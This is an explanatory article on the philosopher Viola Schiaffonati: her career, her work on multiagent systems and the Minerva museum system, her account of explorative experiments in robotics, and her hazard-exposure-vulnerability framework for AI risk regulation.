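# Viola Schiaffonati: philosopher of computing at Politecnico di Milano

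## Who is Viola Schiaffonati, and how did a philosopher come to work in an engineering department?

Viola Schiaffonati is Professor of Logic and Philosophy of Science at Politecnico di Milano. She works in its Department of Electronics, Information and Bioengineering (DEIB), where her colleagues build computers, robots and medical devices. She is best known for asking what counts as an experiment when what is being tested is a program or a robot. In recent years she has also written on the ethics and risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

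Schiaffonati works in the philosophy of computing, which studies what kind of discipline computing is, how it gains knowledge, and how its products affect people. Much of her work is in epistemology, the study of knowledge, including how a method justifies its results. Engineers usually call a trial of a new robot an experiment, even if it has no clear hypothesis to test. Schiaffonati asks what such a trial can justify, and she has developed much of her answer with engineers. Her Politecnico di Milano staff page, *Schiaffonati Viola*, lists experiments in computer engineering, simulation in robotics, and the epistemology and ethics of AI among her current themes.

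### Into the robotics laboratory

Schiaffonati took her laurea (an Italian degree equivalent to a master's) in philosophy at the Università degli Studi di Milano in April 1999. Schiaffonati's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists two conference papers from 1998, one for a congress in Ghent in May and one for Pavia in December, both written with the engineers Marco Somalvico and Francesco Amigoni of Politecnico. She joined Politecnico's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory in 1999 and was still a member 25 years later. She had begun working with engineers before she earned any qualification in philosophy, which largely explains how she came to work in an engineering department.

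She received her doctorate in philosophy of science from the Università degli Studi di Genova in 2004. As a doctoral student, she spent the 2000–2001 academic year at the University of California, Berkeley, as a guest of the philosopher Paolo Mancosu. In November 2000 she gave a talk at Stanford on how AI systems represent knowledge, at the invitation of John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name.

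She then held two post-doctoral positions in Switzerland, the first at the Institute of Applied Philosophy of Lugano's Faculty of Theology from 2004 to 2005, and the second in an institute for communication technologies at the Università della Svizzera italiana from 2005 to 2010. From 2006 she was also a research associate at Politecnico, which made her an assistant professor in 2010 and an associate professor in 2014.

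Italian academics need a national habilitation before a university can appoint them to a full professorship, and Schiaffonati obtained hers on 13 May 2021, according to her *CV Summary* (2024). The CV, dated 28 April 2024, lists her as an associate professor, but her staff page at Politecnico di Milano listed her as a full professor by 27 July 2024. She was therefore promoted between those dates, unless one of the two pages was out of date. Coursera's *Viola Schiaffonati* still gave her old rank in July 2026, as did an older TU Wien page, *Viola Schiaffonati*, in April 2026, although a newer TU Wien profile gives the correct one.

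Her later visiting posts were mostly short. She spent about ten days each at TU Delft (2016), Erlangen-Nürnberg (2018) and Stuttgart (2022), and a month in Vienna in June 2024, split between TU Wien and the Institute for Human Sciences. She was also a visiting professor in Pisa in January 2019.

### Somalvico, Amigoni and Minerva

Schiaffonati called Somalvico her teacher, and she began by working on his subject. With him and Amigoni, she wrote about multiagent systems, in which several programs or robots work together. They were most interested in what they called an agency, a multiagent system whose members all serve a single overall goal. The word comes from Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who pictured the mind as a society of simple agents.

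Schiaffonati (2003), in *A Framework for the Foundation of the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that each agent in an agency has two parts. The operative part does the agent's specialised job and can differ from one agent to the next, while the cooperative part handles interactions with other agents and is the same in all of them. Engineers can therefore add or remove an agent without redesigning the rest, and agents that use quite different methods can work on the same problem.

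The group applied the idea to museums. In Milan in 2001, Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Somalvico presented Minerva, a system to support the composition of museums, a task that people usually regard as creative. In the demonstration by Amigoni and Schiaffonati, Minerva took criteria from museum experts, a set of works from Milan's Archaeological Museum and a building chosen beforehand. From these it produced an ordered arrangement of the works in the building's rooms.

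By 2009 the process had two stages, preparation and allocation. In preparation, a curator sorted the works into ordered groups by period, material, culture, place of origin, function or kind of object. In allocation, Minerva put the works into showcases and the showcases into rooms. It had to leave space for visitors, keep doors and windows clear, and avoid making a room too crowded or too empty. If a group was too small for its room, Minerva prompted the curator to choose between adding the next group and leaving the space empty. At the end the curator could walk through a three-dimensional virtual museum and click on any piece for details.

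In the trials, Minerva's results depended heavily on the curator's choices. The builders used it to arrange 29 works in a historic barracks in central Milan. When they sorted the works by kind and required a separate room for each group, Minerva ran out of rooms and placed only 24, in about 100 seconds. When they sorted by material and let groups share rooms, it placed all 29 but took about 450 seconds.

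Minerva's designers at first wanted it to do the whole job alone. Museum experts, among them the director of the Archaeological Museum, objected that the task was too complex and creative for a machine. They wanted more control, so the designers gave the grouping back to the curator. Archaeologists then judged nearly all the results "reasonable". That is fairly weak evidence of quality, since these archaeologists were already working with the builders and "reasonable" is a low standard. The experts' earlier objection is probably the more useful finding, because the designers learned what Minerva ought to do only by showing it to the people who would use it.

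The project lasted most of a decade. Politecnico di Milano's project page, *Minerva*, lists a 2006 version for a virtual museum of Isola Comacina, an island in Lake Como. Italy's National Research Council funded two of the museum projects, and Schiaffonati was principal investigator of both.

### The 2003 framework

Her first independent position came out of the same work. In the 2003 paper, which she dedicated to Somalvico's memory, she uses agencies as a test case but asks a philosophical question about what the philosophy of AI is and what belongs in it.

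Schiaffonati starts by objecting that since the 1950s people had labeled almost any contact between philosophy and AI "philosophy of AI" without first working out how the two are related. She attributes this partly to AI's lack of a settled definition, and she doesn't expect one because the field expands with each new technical result. She also faults writers for treating philosophy's role as mainly historical, a matter of problems and methods that AI had inherited, and for looking only at what philosophy does for AI.

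She first tries sorting the literature into three groups, which cover the questions AI raised when it began, such as whether a machine can be intelligent; the topics AI and philosophy now share; and the consequences of using AI, including computer ethics. She rejects this scheme because it has no proper place for AI's influence on philosophy. Philosophers had begun to use AI on their own problems. Paul Thagard, for instance, had used neural networks to assess the coherence of scientific explanations. Schiaffonati thinks philosophers of AI have to study this influence, although philosophers of science do not usually study how a science affects philosophy.

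McCarthy had offered a reason why AI and philosophy are unusually close: a program with human-level intelligence would itself need some philosophical attitudes, above all about knowledge. Schiaffonati accepts the closeness but thinks this explains only part of it. Her framework separates the two directions of influence. Within each she distinguishes a foundational level, where the philosophy of AI is a field with its own subject matter, from a methodological level, where it is a set of tools. On the side of philosophy's influence she also separates history from concepts. That gives six places:

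| Level | Philosophy's influence on AI: history | Philosophy's influence on AI: concepts | AI's influence on philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Shared problems, such as how knowledge connects with action | Basic ideas, such as what an artefact needs to count as intelligent | Revised theories, such as accounts of the mind in terms of its mechanisms |
| Methodological | Shared tools, such as a theory of intention that helps in designing languages for artificial agents | Criticism of the notions AI relies on, such as rationality | AI programs applied to philosophical problems, such as Thagard's networks |

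She tests the scheme on a "scientific agency", a multiagent system for scientific discovery. The system could help scientists form hypotheses or find laws in their data. Engineers would need a clear account of cooperation to build it, and philosophy would contribute to AI by providing one. The system could also represent what scientists have found. Schiaffonati follows the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Ronald Giere in seeing discovery as the making of adequate models, and she proposes building each model into an agent. AI would then give philosophers of science a more rigorous description of their subject, which could even run on a computer.

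One machine could do both jobs. The models that scientists produced with its help would become new agents inside it, and the enlarged machine would help the scientists produce more models, without end. Schiaffonati calls this circular evolution. Since the two directions of influence can no longer be separated in such a machine, she adds another column to the framework for cases where philosophy and AI work jointly.

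This is not a very hard test. The example came from Schiaffonati's own laboratory, and no scientific agency existed yet; she lists the first prototypes as future work. If a planned machine fits the categories, they are usable, but that doesn't show they are the right ones. The extra column also seems a little too easy. Schiaffonati anticipates the objection that a foundation would oversimplify a varied field, and she answers that hers can be updated as cases come in. That is a fair reply, but a scheme that adds a column whenever a case straddles two others is hard to prove wrong. The argument about direction doesn't depend on any of this, because philosophers were in fact borrowing from AI, and a philosophy of AI that left the borrowing out would have been incomplete.

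*The influence of engineering theory and practice on philosophy of AI*, a 2013 chapter Schiaffonati wrote with Mario Verdicchio, questions earlier attempts to give the philosophy of AI a systematic foundation as part of the philosophy of science. Those attempts treated AI as a science whose main aim is to answer questions about intelligence. The criticism applies at least in part to her own 2003 paper, which formally placed the philosophy of AI within the philosophy of information but also took the philosophy of mathematics as a model and contained little about engineering as a practice. Her view was already changing by 2008, when she spoke in London on the move "from philosophy of science to philosophy of engineering", with AI as her case.

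### Patrick Suppes and the details of science

The other early influence was Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who combined formal work on scientific theories with close attention to how scientists measure and experiment. Schiaffonati visited Stanford at his invitation in 2002, 2004 and 2006. She also spent a month at the university's Suppes Center for the Interdisciplinary Study of Science and Technology in October 2005, with a grant for a project on computational models in engineering.

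She also published on Patrick Suppes during the period of her museum work. In 2006 she published an Italian article whose title translates as "Reflecting on the details of science: Patrick Suppes and models", and with Claudia Arrighi she reviewed his book *Representation and Invariance of Scientific Structures*. Her main publication on him is *Formal Methods and Empirical Practices* (2012), a book of conversations with Suppes that she wrote with Roberta Ferrario. She seems to have been attracted by the pairing in its title, a philosophy that combines logic and mathematics with attention to laboratory work. She spoke at the Stanford symposium for his ninetieth birthday in March 2012, and in 2015 she and Ferrario gave a paper in Helsinki on his last work, again with experimental practice in the title.

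It is hard to say how much of her later approach comes from Suppes, since she would have encountered experiments anyway through Amigoni and the robotics laboratory. But the timing suggests that he had some influence. Up to 2003 she wrote mostly about agencies and what they might do for science. In October 2004 she gave a lecture at the Suppes Center on the epistemology of computer simulation, or what people can learn about a process from a program that imitates it. In a 2006 talk she considered representing and experimenting together. By 2009 she was asking how far simulations can serve as experiments, and that year she, Amigoni and Monica Reggiani published a comparison of experiments in mobile robotics with experiments in the sciences.

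## What did she and her collaborators conclude about experiments in computing and robotics?

Schiaffonati and her collaborators concluded that better methods could make robot trials more like the controlled experiments of natural science, but only partly, because nobody can list in advance everything a robot will encounter outside the laboratory. She therefore proposed a separate category, the explorative experiment. She developed this idea between 2009 and 2015, largely by reading what other researchers had published as experiments.

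### Is building a machine an experiment?

She joined a much older dispute. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote in 1976 that each new machine is an experiment, because its builders put a question to nature by building it and find an answer by watching it run. They thought a few runs were often enough, since an engineer can inspect a program, find the flaw and try again. In 1980 the computer scientist Peter Denning objected that building a system to "see what happens" is not science. He wanted a clear plan for testing a clear hypothesis, and he warned that without one nobody would take computing seriously in the end.

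In *Computing and Experiments*, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio (2013) fully accept neither position. They object that Newell and Simon gave no principles for telling a good experiment from a bad one, and that Denning reduced science to classifying what people learn from observation. They define a controlled experiment as a set of observations and actions performed in a controlled context to support a hypothesis. Colouring a drop of water with a reagent to bring out the microorganisms and then looking at it through a microscope can be an experiment, while just looking at the drop is only observation. The experimenter chooses which factors to study and keeps the others from interfering, which is why so much of this work happens in laboratories.

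Schiaffonati and her collaborators doubt that computing can adopt the rules for experiments from physics unchanged. Physicists should stand outside the phenomenon they study, whereas engineers usually test things they have built. Proof cannot replace testing, though McCarthy once hoped it would, because gaps remain between the model, the algorithm, the computer and the world. They still think that rigorous methods are better than do-it-yourself ones.

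People in computing also use the word "experiment" for quite different things. Matti Tedre, who has written on the history and philosophy of the field, found at least five uses, and Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, takes them as her starting point:

- A feasibility experiment demonstrates that engineers can build a technology and that it works.
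- A trial experiment evaluates some aspects of a system, with variables chosen in advance.
- A field experiment evaluates such aspects in the real world.
- A comparison experiment looks for the best of several solutions to one problem.
- A controlled experiment aims at generalisation and prediction, and comes closest to the natural sciences.

Tedre was recording usage. He agreed with critics who say that a feasibility demonstration isn't an experiment in the scientific sense.

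### Robots and programmers

In 2009 Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati, in *An insightful comparison between experiments in mobile robotics and in science*, examined 17 papers on localization and mapping, in which a robot works out where it is and builds a map of its surroundings. They assessed the papers by three principles from physics. Comparison means knowing earlier results and comparing new ones with them. Reproducibility and repeatability mean that other people can get the same result, and that it holds over many trials at different times and places. Justification and explanation mean that the data support the conclusions and that someone has tried to explain why the data came out as they did.

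Taken together, the papers covered all three principles, but almost no single paper did. Most authors tested their robot in only one environment, often a university building. When they compared their system with another, they often didn't report how they had tuned the parameters. Many judged a map by looking at it. Measuring a map's accuracy requires an accurate map to compare it with, so researchers can properly test a mapping robot only in places where they already have one.

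Seventeen papers is a small sample, and the three admit some subjective bias in choosing it (one of the papers is Amigoni's own). But they took the papers from well-regarded journals and conferences, which if anything should have made the field look better than it was. They attributed the shortcomings they found to the pressure to publish, the time it takes to run robots, and a debate on method that was still at an early stage. Physicists use experiments to test theories, and the three left open what takes the place of theory in robotics.

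Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio later surveyed 95 robotics papers from a conference on autonomous agents. Drawing on both surveys, Schiaffonati says that none of the robotics experiments they considered properly counts as controlled. Researchers had begun to share data and code, but they seldom reported anomalies and made little use of statistics.

In *Rethinking Experiments in a Socio-Technical Perspective*, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio (2015) examined the 50 most cited papers of 2003–2012 in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. They classed 11 as controlled experiments, seven with human subjects and four without. In one of the seven, 44 paid professionals maintained programs written with and without design patterns, which are proven solutions that programmers reuse. The experiment repeated an earlier study in which 29 volunteers had worked with pen and paper, but this time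 the participants used a real programming environment.

Even these experimenters could not control everything about their subjects. Five of the seven studies relied mainly on university students. In one, the Spanish students worked in their own language while the Italians had to read English, and some needed extra time to ask what a sentence meant. In another, the students always saw the same assignment first, so tiredness may have affected their work on the second. A better design would remove both faults, but not the difference between a laboratory and a company. Several of the professionals in the design-pattern study abandoned a program that did not work, which people in industry cannot do.

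Schiaffonati and Verdicchio conclude that software engineering involves socio-technical systems, which combine devices with people and institutions. Their main example is civil aviation, which needs air traffic controllers, airlines and regulations as well as aircraft and computers. They want researchers to study such systems with the tools of the social sciences as well as the natural sciences.

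The contrast between the two fields is probably real, but the counts exaggerate it because a journal devoted to empirical methods will naturally publish more controlled experiments than a conference on autonomous agents. The label also seems too generous for at least one of the seven studies, in which researchers built a model to predict software defects from questionnaires to managers on 31 projects.

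### Competitions as experiments

Schiaffonati worked with Amigoni, Matteo Matteucci and others on a practical response, the robot competitions of the European project RoCKIn. According to the project's record on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, competitions tested complete robots while researchers tested their parts, and a growing gap between the two could make competition results less useful to industry.

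RoCKIn therefore used task benchmarks for the complete robot and functionality benchmarks for its sub-systems. According to the slides *Using Competitions and Simulations*, judges scored a task by recording whether the robot had reached each of a set of achievements, and they scored a function, such as object recognition or localization, with a quantitative measure. The home league, which *RoCKIn@Home* describes, had three benchmarks of each kind, all set in a model apartment with lamps and shutters on a wireless network. One of the tasks was called "Getting to know my home".

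The slides place RoCKIn closest to Tedre's comparison experiments, which seems right. The rules fix the apartment, the tasks and the scoring, so every team faces much the same conditions, and the builders do not score their own robots. A yes-or-no result can show that one robot managed a task and another failed, but not why. The functionality scores help because a team whose robot brings the wrong object can check whether its object recognition was at fault. In 2009 Amigoni and his co-authors complained that researchers often could not test a mapping module separately from the rest of the robot.

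But competing robots differ in both hardware and software, and nobody varies one factor while holding the others constant. A competition can therefore satisfy the comparison principle well and still explain little. The European Robotics League adopted the approach, and *Benchmarking Functionalities of Domestic Service Robots Through Scientific Competitions*, which Matteucci co-wrote in 2019, proposes only that competitions "may play the role of scientific experiments".

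### The explorative experiment

In the 2015 paper, which came out in print in 2016, Schiaffonati partly accepts that this is because robotics is a young field and will catch up, but she thinks the main reasons lie in the work itself. Autonomous robots are complex enough to surprise their designers, and they have to act among people and objects that nobody has described to them. She argues that the engineers' work is a different kind of activity from a controlled experiment, rather than a poor version of one.

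Her argument begins with the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between epistemic experiments, which people use to learn how the natural world works, and directly action-guiding experiments. In a directly action-guiding experiment, the experimenter looks for an outcome that is itself a goal people have, and tests an intervention that they might use outside the experiment to achieve it. A clinical trial of a painkiller is an example, since patients want less pain and doctors might prescribe the drug. Another is a systematic test of a robot that helps an elderly person at home. The experimenter wants the robot and the person to interact properly, and the robot will afterwards use the settings that work in the test.

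She then turns to philosophers of science who had written about "exploratory" experiments. Friedrich Steinle, for example, used the term for early research on electromagnetism, in which physicists looked systematically for regularities before they had a well-formed theory. Schiaffonati borrows the idea but writes "explorative". The philosophers who discuss exploratory experiments mostly want to know how far an experiment depends on theory, and she thinks it isn't even clear what a theory in computer engineering would be. The 2009 paper had left that question open, and she sets it aside. She keeps their point that some systems are too complicated to investigate by starting from a theory.

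She defines an explorative experiment as a directly action-guiding experiment with three features. It tests an artefact, something people have built for a purpose. It investigates what the artefact can do in its environment instead of testing a hypothesis, because there is no proper theory from which to derive one. The experimenter also cannot control the factors from the beginning, so part of the control comes after the artefact has entered its environment.

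Her main example is a robot that searches for victims after a disaster. It has to travel from A to B, and its designers have taught it to avoid obstacles with straight sides, but in the rubble it meets a round one. The robot may choose the wrong response, or it may choose a good one but steer badly. A bug may disrupt the program that decides where to go, or the wheels may slip and keep the robot from carrying out a correct decision. Ordinary software testing can catch the bug. It helps much less with the other failures, because they depend on the ground and the objects around the robot. The designers could hardly have known in advance which features of the place their model had left out.

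The example shows why engineers have to observe what happens, but it is weaker evidence that they can never run a controlled experiment. Once they know that round obstacles cause trouble, they can put barrels of several sizes in a laboratory and vary the size. Schiaffonati could best reply that somebody had to find out about round obstacles first, and she does say that explorative experiments can reveal patterns from which later scientists form hypotheses. On that reading, many explorative experiments are an early stage of controlled ones, and her distinction between an immature field and an intrinsically different one becomes less clear.

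### Control after the fact

The traditional idea of control assumes that the experimenter can change the system from outside. Kroes (2016), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that this assumption fails when the experiment introduces a new socio-technical system, because nobody controls such a system from outside. Schiaffonati cautiously applies this argument to robots. By "society" she means only the people who actually use the robot, which she admits is a weak sense of the word.

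Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology who treats society as a laboratory for new technologies, was willing to drop control as a defining feature of experiments. He speaks of experiments in society, on society and by society, and requires only that the phenomenon result from an intervention and that learning be one of the aims. Schiaffonati accepts both conditions but does not think they are enough. People intervene in the world all the time, and she wants to avoid the conclusion that social experiments are always under way, whether or not anyone notices. She follows the philosopher Hans Radder, who holds that a successful experiment needs some stability and reproducibility, and therefore some control. She therefore weakens the requirement instead of dropping it, and proposes *a posteriori* control, which is exercised partly after the artefact is in use.

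Schiaffonati distinguishes *a posteriori* control from ordinary monitoring and repair by listing what the experimenter still controls in the rescue case. The experimenter sets the question to explore, organises the robot's behaviours for the trial, and can reconsider a failure such as wheel slip after it happens. Schiaffonati also counts measuring performance, explaining the data and generalising the solution as weaker forms of control. A technician who sees a robot's wheels slip and fits better tyres also intervenes after the fact, but only needs that robot to work, whereas the experimenter wants to learn something that will hold for other robots and other places.

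The distinction is reasonable, but it seems to be about purpose more than control. The experimenter sets the question and organises the behaviours before the trial, which is control of the usual kind. Measuring and explaining come later, but they do not hold any factor fixed. The experimenter therefore differs from the technician mainly in aiming to learn, which was already van de Poel's condition. Schiaffonati calls her account very preliminary and expects *a posteriori* control to take different forms in different fields.

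A stronger case for control comes from repetition. If engineers send the robot out, discover that it has trouble with round obstacles, and choose the obstacles for the next trial accordingly, they are controlling a factor they could not have named at the start. The 2015 paper describes such a loop, in which engineers use what they learn from each trial to improve the artefact, but Schiaffonati doesn't base her defence of control on it.

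### Books, simulations and machine learning

In *Computer, robot ed esperimenti*, a book for Italian readers, Schiaffonati (2020) again proposes the explorative experiment. She starts with what a computer engineer would almost certainly say, that experiments test hypotheses and that repeatability helps make computer engineering a true science. She then examines what engineers in AI and autonomous robotics actually do and finds that their practice and aims are very different from those of natural scientists.

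Engineers can control everything in a simulated building, so simulation might seem to avoid the problem. In *Simulations Used as Experiments in Autonomous Mobile Robotics*, Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati asked what simulations are in that field and what part they play in its experiments. In *Experimenting with computing and in computing* (2017), Schiaffonati distinguishes experiments with computers, as in simulation, from experiments in computing, which test the computer system itself. She doesn't count every simulation as an experiment, since a teacher may run one only to illustrate a lesson. She returned to robot simulations in work with the philosopher Edoardo Datteri in 2019 and 2023.

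Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, doubts that simulation is enough on its own, because engineers often cannot say why a simulated result should hold in the real world. Laboratory tests have a similar weakness, since a robot's vision system may be trained on tidy laboratory data and then used in very different scenes.

The 2022 paper is mainly about what she calls severe uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that is hard to express even as a probability. Machine learning increases this uncertainty. In older AI, a designer wrote the model, such as the rules and positions of a chess game, and made informed corrections when the program played badly. With machine learning, the designer picks only a family of models, such as neural networks, and a program builds the actual model from data. If the result is poor, the designer mostly uses trial and error to improve it. Schiaffonati cites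 a study of networks that let a vehicle recognise places, in which some networks trained to sort scenes into categories did better than networks trained to recognise objects. She thinks nobody could have predicted this without running the experiments.

She also imagines a team of robots searching a building after a gas leak. The robots can have either long-range sensors and move slowly, or short-range sensors and move faster. She says that nobody can choose between the two configurations before sending the robots in, because no framework for predicting their performance exists. This is a good example of uncertainty but an odd one for exploration, because the hypothesis is clear (one configuration will find more victims in the time available) and a comparison experiment could test it in a range of buildings. It is harder to know whether the result would hold in the next building. Amigoni and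 others were already working on ways to predict a robot's performance in a place where it had not yet operated, so some of this uncertainty may be temporary.

The later paper also changes the definition slightly. The 2015 definition excluded hypothesis testing. In 2022 Schiaffonati says only that experimenters cannot always formulate their hypotheses clearly, and she includes testing whether an artefact meets its specifications. But a specification is close to a hypothesis. If a robot is supposed to locate every victim within a set time, the experimenter can count the victims it missed, and Denning would have had little objection to such a test. The change makes the idea more useful to engineers but somewhat weakens the contrast with controlled experiments.

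In 2022 Schiaffonati puts more weight on the fact that artefacts have functions. A rescue robot, unlike an electron, can be good or bad, so whoever tests it is also judging it. That person has usually designed it too, and so lacks the independence that scientists rely on to limit the effects of prejudice. She treats this mostly as a fact about engineering and spends little time on remedies, though a competition like RoCKIn, with its common rules and outside scoring, is a partial one. She recommends that engineers introduce robots gradually, watch the effects and revise the design at each step, an approach she also defends on ethical grounds. This gives *a posteriori* control more substance than it had in 2015, since engineers use the results of each trial to decide how far the next one goes.

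Her concern with function also leads her to disagree with "Machine Behaviour", a 2019 proposal by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues to study complex machines as researchers study animals, using the methods of the behavioural sciences. Schiaffonati thinks engineering needs its own experimental method. The two approaches are probably more compatible than she allows. A behavioural scientist can record what a robot does in a crowd without knowing its purpose. Engineers could use that record, but they would still need a specification to judge whether the robot had done well.

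## What does she say about the ethics and risks of AI and robots?

Schiaffonati's ethics follows from her view of experiments. Designers who cannot predict everything a robot will do among people also cannot predict all the harm it may cause, so she wants engineers to introduce new systems gradually and keep studying them in use. In her later work she breaks AI risk into parts so that regulators can see more ways of reducing it, and she defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" against philosophers who think it makes no sense.

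### Robots as experimental technologies

In "Ethics for Robots as Experimental Technologies" (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2018), Amigoni and Schiaffonati discuss the ethics of experimental technologies, which are so new that nobody can reliably know their benefits and harms before people use them. They apply the term mainly to autonomous robots in unstructured surroundings. Engineers have more experience with industrial and medical robots, which work in more controlled settings.

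Amigoni and Schiaffonati think it is necessary to anticipate the harms and write moral and legal rules before the robots arrive, but that this is often not enough, partly because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time the harm appears, the technology is often very hard to change.

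They propose that engineers start with mock-ups in a laboratory and move gradually towards real places and real users. These trials are explorative experiments, meant to complement anticipation. That seems right, since somebody has to guess at the worst harms before the first trial.

A gradual trial can still hurt people, so Amigoni and Schiaffonati borrow ethical conditions that van de Poel published in 2016 for experiments with new technologies. They apply the conditions to search-and-rescue robots, using the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American competition for disaster robots, and the nuclear emergency at Fukushima as examples. One condition is that designers must be able to contain unexpected harm during a trial. Amigoni and Schiaffonati suggest that other robots could stop one that is causing harm, or protect especially vulnerable people.

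The organisers of a competition can slow it down or stop it, and it has no real victims, whereas nobody could introduce robots gradually at Fukushima. The approach therefore suits preparing for a disaster better than responding to one. The robots meant to step in would also be experimental, and could fail for the same reasons as the first one. Another of van de Poel's conditions is that the roles in running an experiment be separate, which is hard to meet when the designer is also the experimenter.

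Schiaffonati returned to rescue robots in 2022, arguing that explorative experiments offer both an epistemological and an ethical framework for dealing with severe uncertainty. The ethical part of her argument relies heavily on van de Poel. A trial may measure how often a robot injures survivors, but it cannot determine whether a rate of one in fifty is acceptable.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

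She works on AI risk with Giacomo Zanotti, a colleague in DEIB, and Daniele Chiffi of Politecnico's Department of Architecture and Urban Studies. They start from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and regulates them accordingly. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that people still lack a general framework for thinking about such risks, and takes one from research on natural disasters.

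That research divides risk into three components. *AI-Related Risk* (Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti, 2026), the slides for a talk Schiaffonati gave in Vienna on 5 May 2026, explains them using the example of a volcano. The hazard is the source of possible harm, here the eruption. The exposure is the people and buildings near the volcano. The vulnerability is whatever makes them more or less easily harmed, such as old age.

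The division helps because different measures act on different components. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, a companion chapter by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, shows this for earthquakes. It doesn't do the same for an AI system, but the method is easy to apply to one. The last column below applies it to a "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, which the Vienna slides link to emotional dependence.

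| Component | Earthquake: what people can do | Griefbot: what people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Nothing, since nobody can prevent an earthquake | Redesign the bot so that it doesn't encourage constant use, or withdraw it from sale |
| Exposure | Limit the number of people and buildings in the areas most at risk | Stop companies from advertising it to everyone who has lost a relative |
| Vulnerability | Make buildings safer and plan evacuations | Offer it only alongside counselling |

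The three also use the components to explain why very different AI systems can all be risky. Some pose a serious hazard. If a system that manages road traffic fails, people can die, and a biased program for predicting reoffending can keep someone in prison unjustly. Others have high exposure. A recommender system, which chooses what people see on a social network, doesn't usually endanger lives, but the largest platforms each have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so even a mild tendency to manipulate or addict people affects many of them. Care robots and griefbots are risky mainly because their users are vulnerable.

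The AI Act's list of high-risk systems left out recommender systems until amendments of June 2023 added them, according to the Vienna slides. Schiaffonati and her colleagues explain the addition in terms of exposure. But the final Act left recommender systems out again, so the example is better evidence that lawmakers can overlook exposure than that they have learned to consider it.

Zanotti and colleagues say that a large enough hazard seems to make a system high-risk whatever its exposure and vulnerability. This fits poorly with the disaster model, in which risk depends on all three together. An eruption on an uninhabited island is a large hazard that harms nobody, and a traffic system cannot cause accidents on an empty road. They probably mean that the hazard is enough given normal traffic.

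*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adapts a similar scheme from climate research and adds a fourth factor, response. It treats severity as depending on the hazard, what is exposed to it and vulnerability. These three components mostly spell out what the Act's definition leaves implicit, since anyone who estimates severity properly will ask how many people a failure would reach and how well they could cope with it. Separating them is still useful, because a regulator with only a single estimate of severity cannot tell which measure would lower it.

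### Risks without probabilities

The 2024 paper makes the stronger claim that the analysis is particularly useful for general-purpose and experimental AI systems, whose risks are often hard to analyse before and after release. The companion chapter explains the difficulty. Someone who rolls a fair die knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. In most real cases people are less sure but can still give a range of probabilities, which they cannot do under severe uncertainty.

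The chapter's main example is general-purpose systems, such as large language models, because people can use them for tasks they weren't trained to do. If a model can write code, people will foreseeably try to make it write malware, but Zanotti and colleagues don't see how anyone could estimate the probability of this before the model is in wide use. The other two components are no easier to estimate, since nobody knows in advance who will use the model, what they will use it for, or who will be harmed if it goes wrong.

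This seems to count against the 2024 paper. If all three components of risk are hard to estimate for a general-purpose system, it isn't clear why separating them should help most with such systems. The best answer is probably that separating them helps people decide what to do even when they can't measure the risk. A company that cannot estimate the chance of malware can still train the model to refuse requests for it (hazard), release the model to a small group first (exposure) and help other firms repair weak software (vulnerability).

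Two systems can sometimes be ranked without a probability. If one is worse than the other on all three components, it is riskier. In most real comparisons, though, each system is worse in some respect. A recommender system has higher exposure than a care robot, for example, but the robot's users are more vulnerable. Neither the chapter nor the slides give a rule for weighing exposure against vulnerability, so a regulator who has to assign each system to one of the Act's four levels needs some other basis for the judgement.

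The point about missing data has also weakened since the chapter came out in 2024, less than two years after chatbots based on large language models became widely available. Developers now have much longer records of how people use and misuse these chatbots, although a new model may have abilities that those records don't cover.

### When risks combine

In the first half of the Vienna talk Schiaffonati took risks one at a time, and in the second half she asked what happens when they interact. Her slides borrow three relations between hazards from research on natural disasters:

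- One hazard triggers another. A glucose monitor misreads a patient's blood sugar, and the insulin pump connected to it gives the wrong dose.
- One hazard makes another more likely. A diagnostic program gives an inaccurate result, and the final diagnosis is more likely to be wrong because the doctor relies on the program too much.
- One hazard speeds up or weakens another. A wrong treatment suggested by an AI system can make a disease progress faster, while a power cut that shuts down the hospital's AI tools also stops them from giving bad advice.

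This multi-hazard analysis treats exposure and vulnerability as fixed, while a multi-risk analysis also considers how the hazards change them. The main example is again an insulin pump, this time with a monitor trained on one patient's glucose patterns. The patient then develops a second disease, too mild to notice, that changes those patterns. As a result, the monitor estimates the glucose level incorrectly and the pump gives the wrong dose, which makes complications of diabetes more likely or more severe. Meanwhile, the people involved have come to rely on the device and check it less, which makes the patient more vulnerable to its errors.

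A test of the monitor on the patient's old data would find nothing wrong, and a doctor who looked only at the new disease might think it harmless. The danger becomes clear when someone considers the device, the disease and the users' habits together. Schiaffonati therefore treats AI systems as parts of socio-technical systems, in which people and institutions can also be sources of risk. A self-driving car may misclassify an object, a pedestrian may behave badly, or the law may have no effective rule for the situation. The parts of the system may also serve different goals. For example, cars that exchange data can improve traffic safety and efficiency but reduce their passengers' privacy.

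TU Wien announced in *AI-related Risks* (2026) that the talk would aim at a comprehensive and general framework. The slides provide a useful vocabulary but no method for finding the interactions that matter. With ten hazards, there are 90 possible effects of one on another, and most of them will be trivial. Engineers already have some ways to trace how failures spread through a machine, and the next step would be to show that a multi-risk analysis catches something those methods miss.

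### Extinction and regulation

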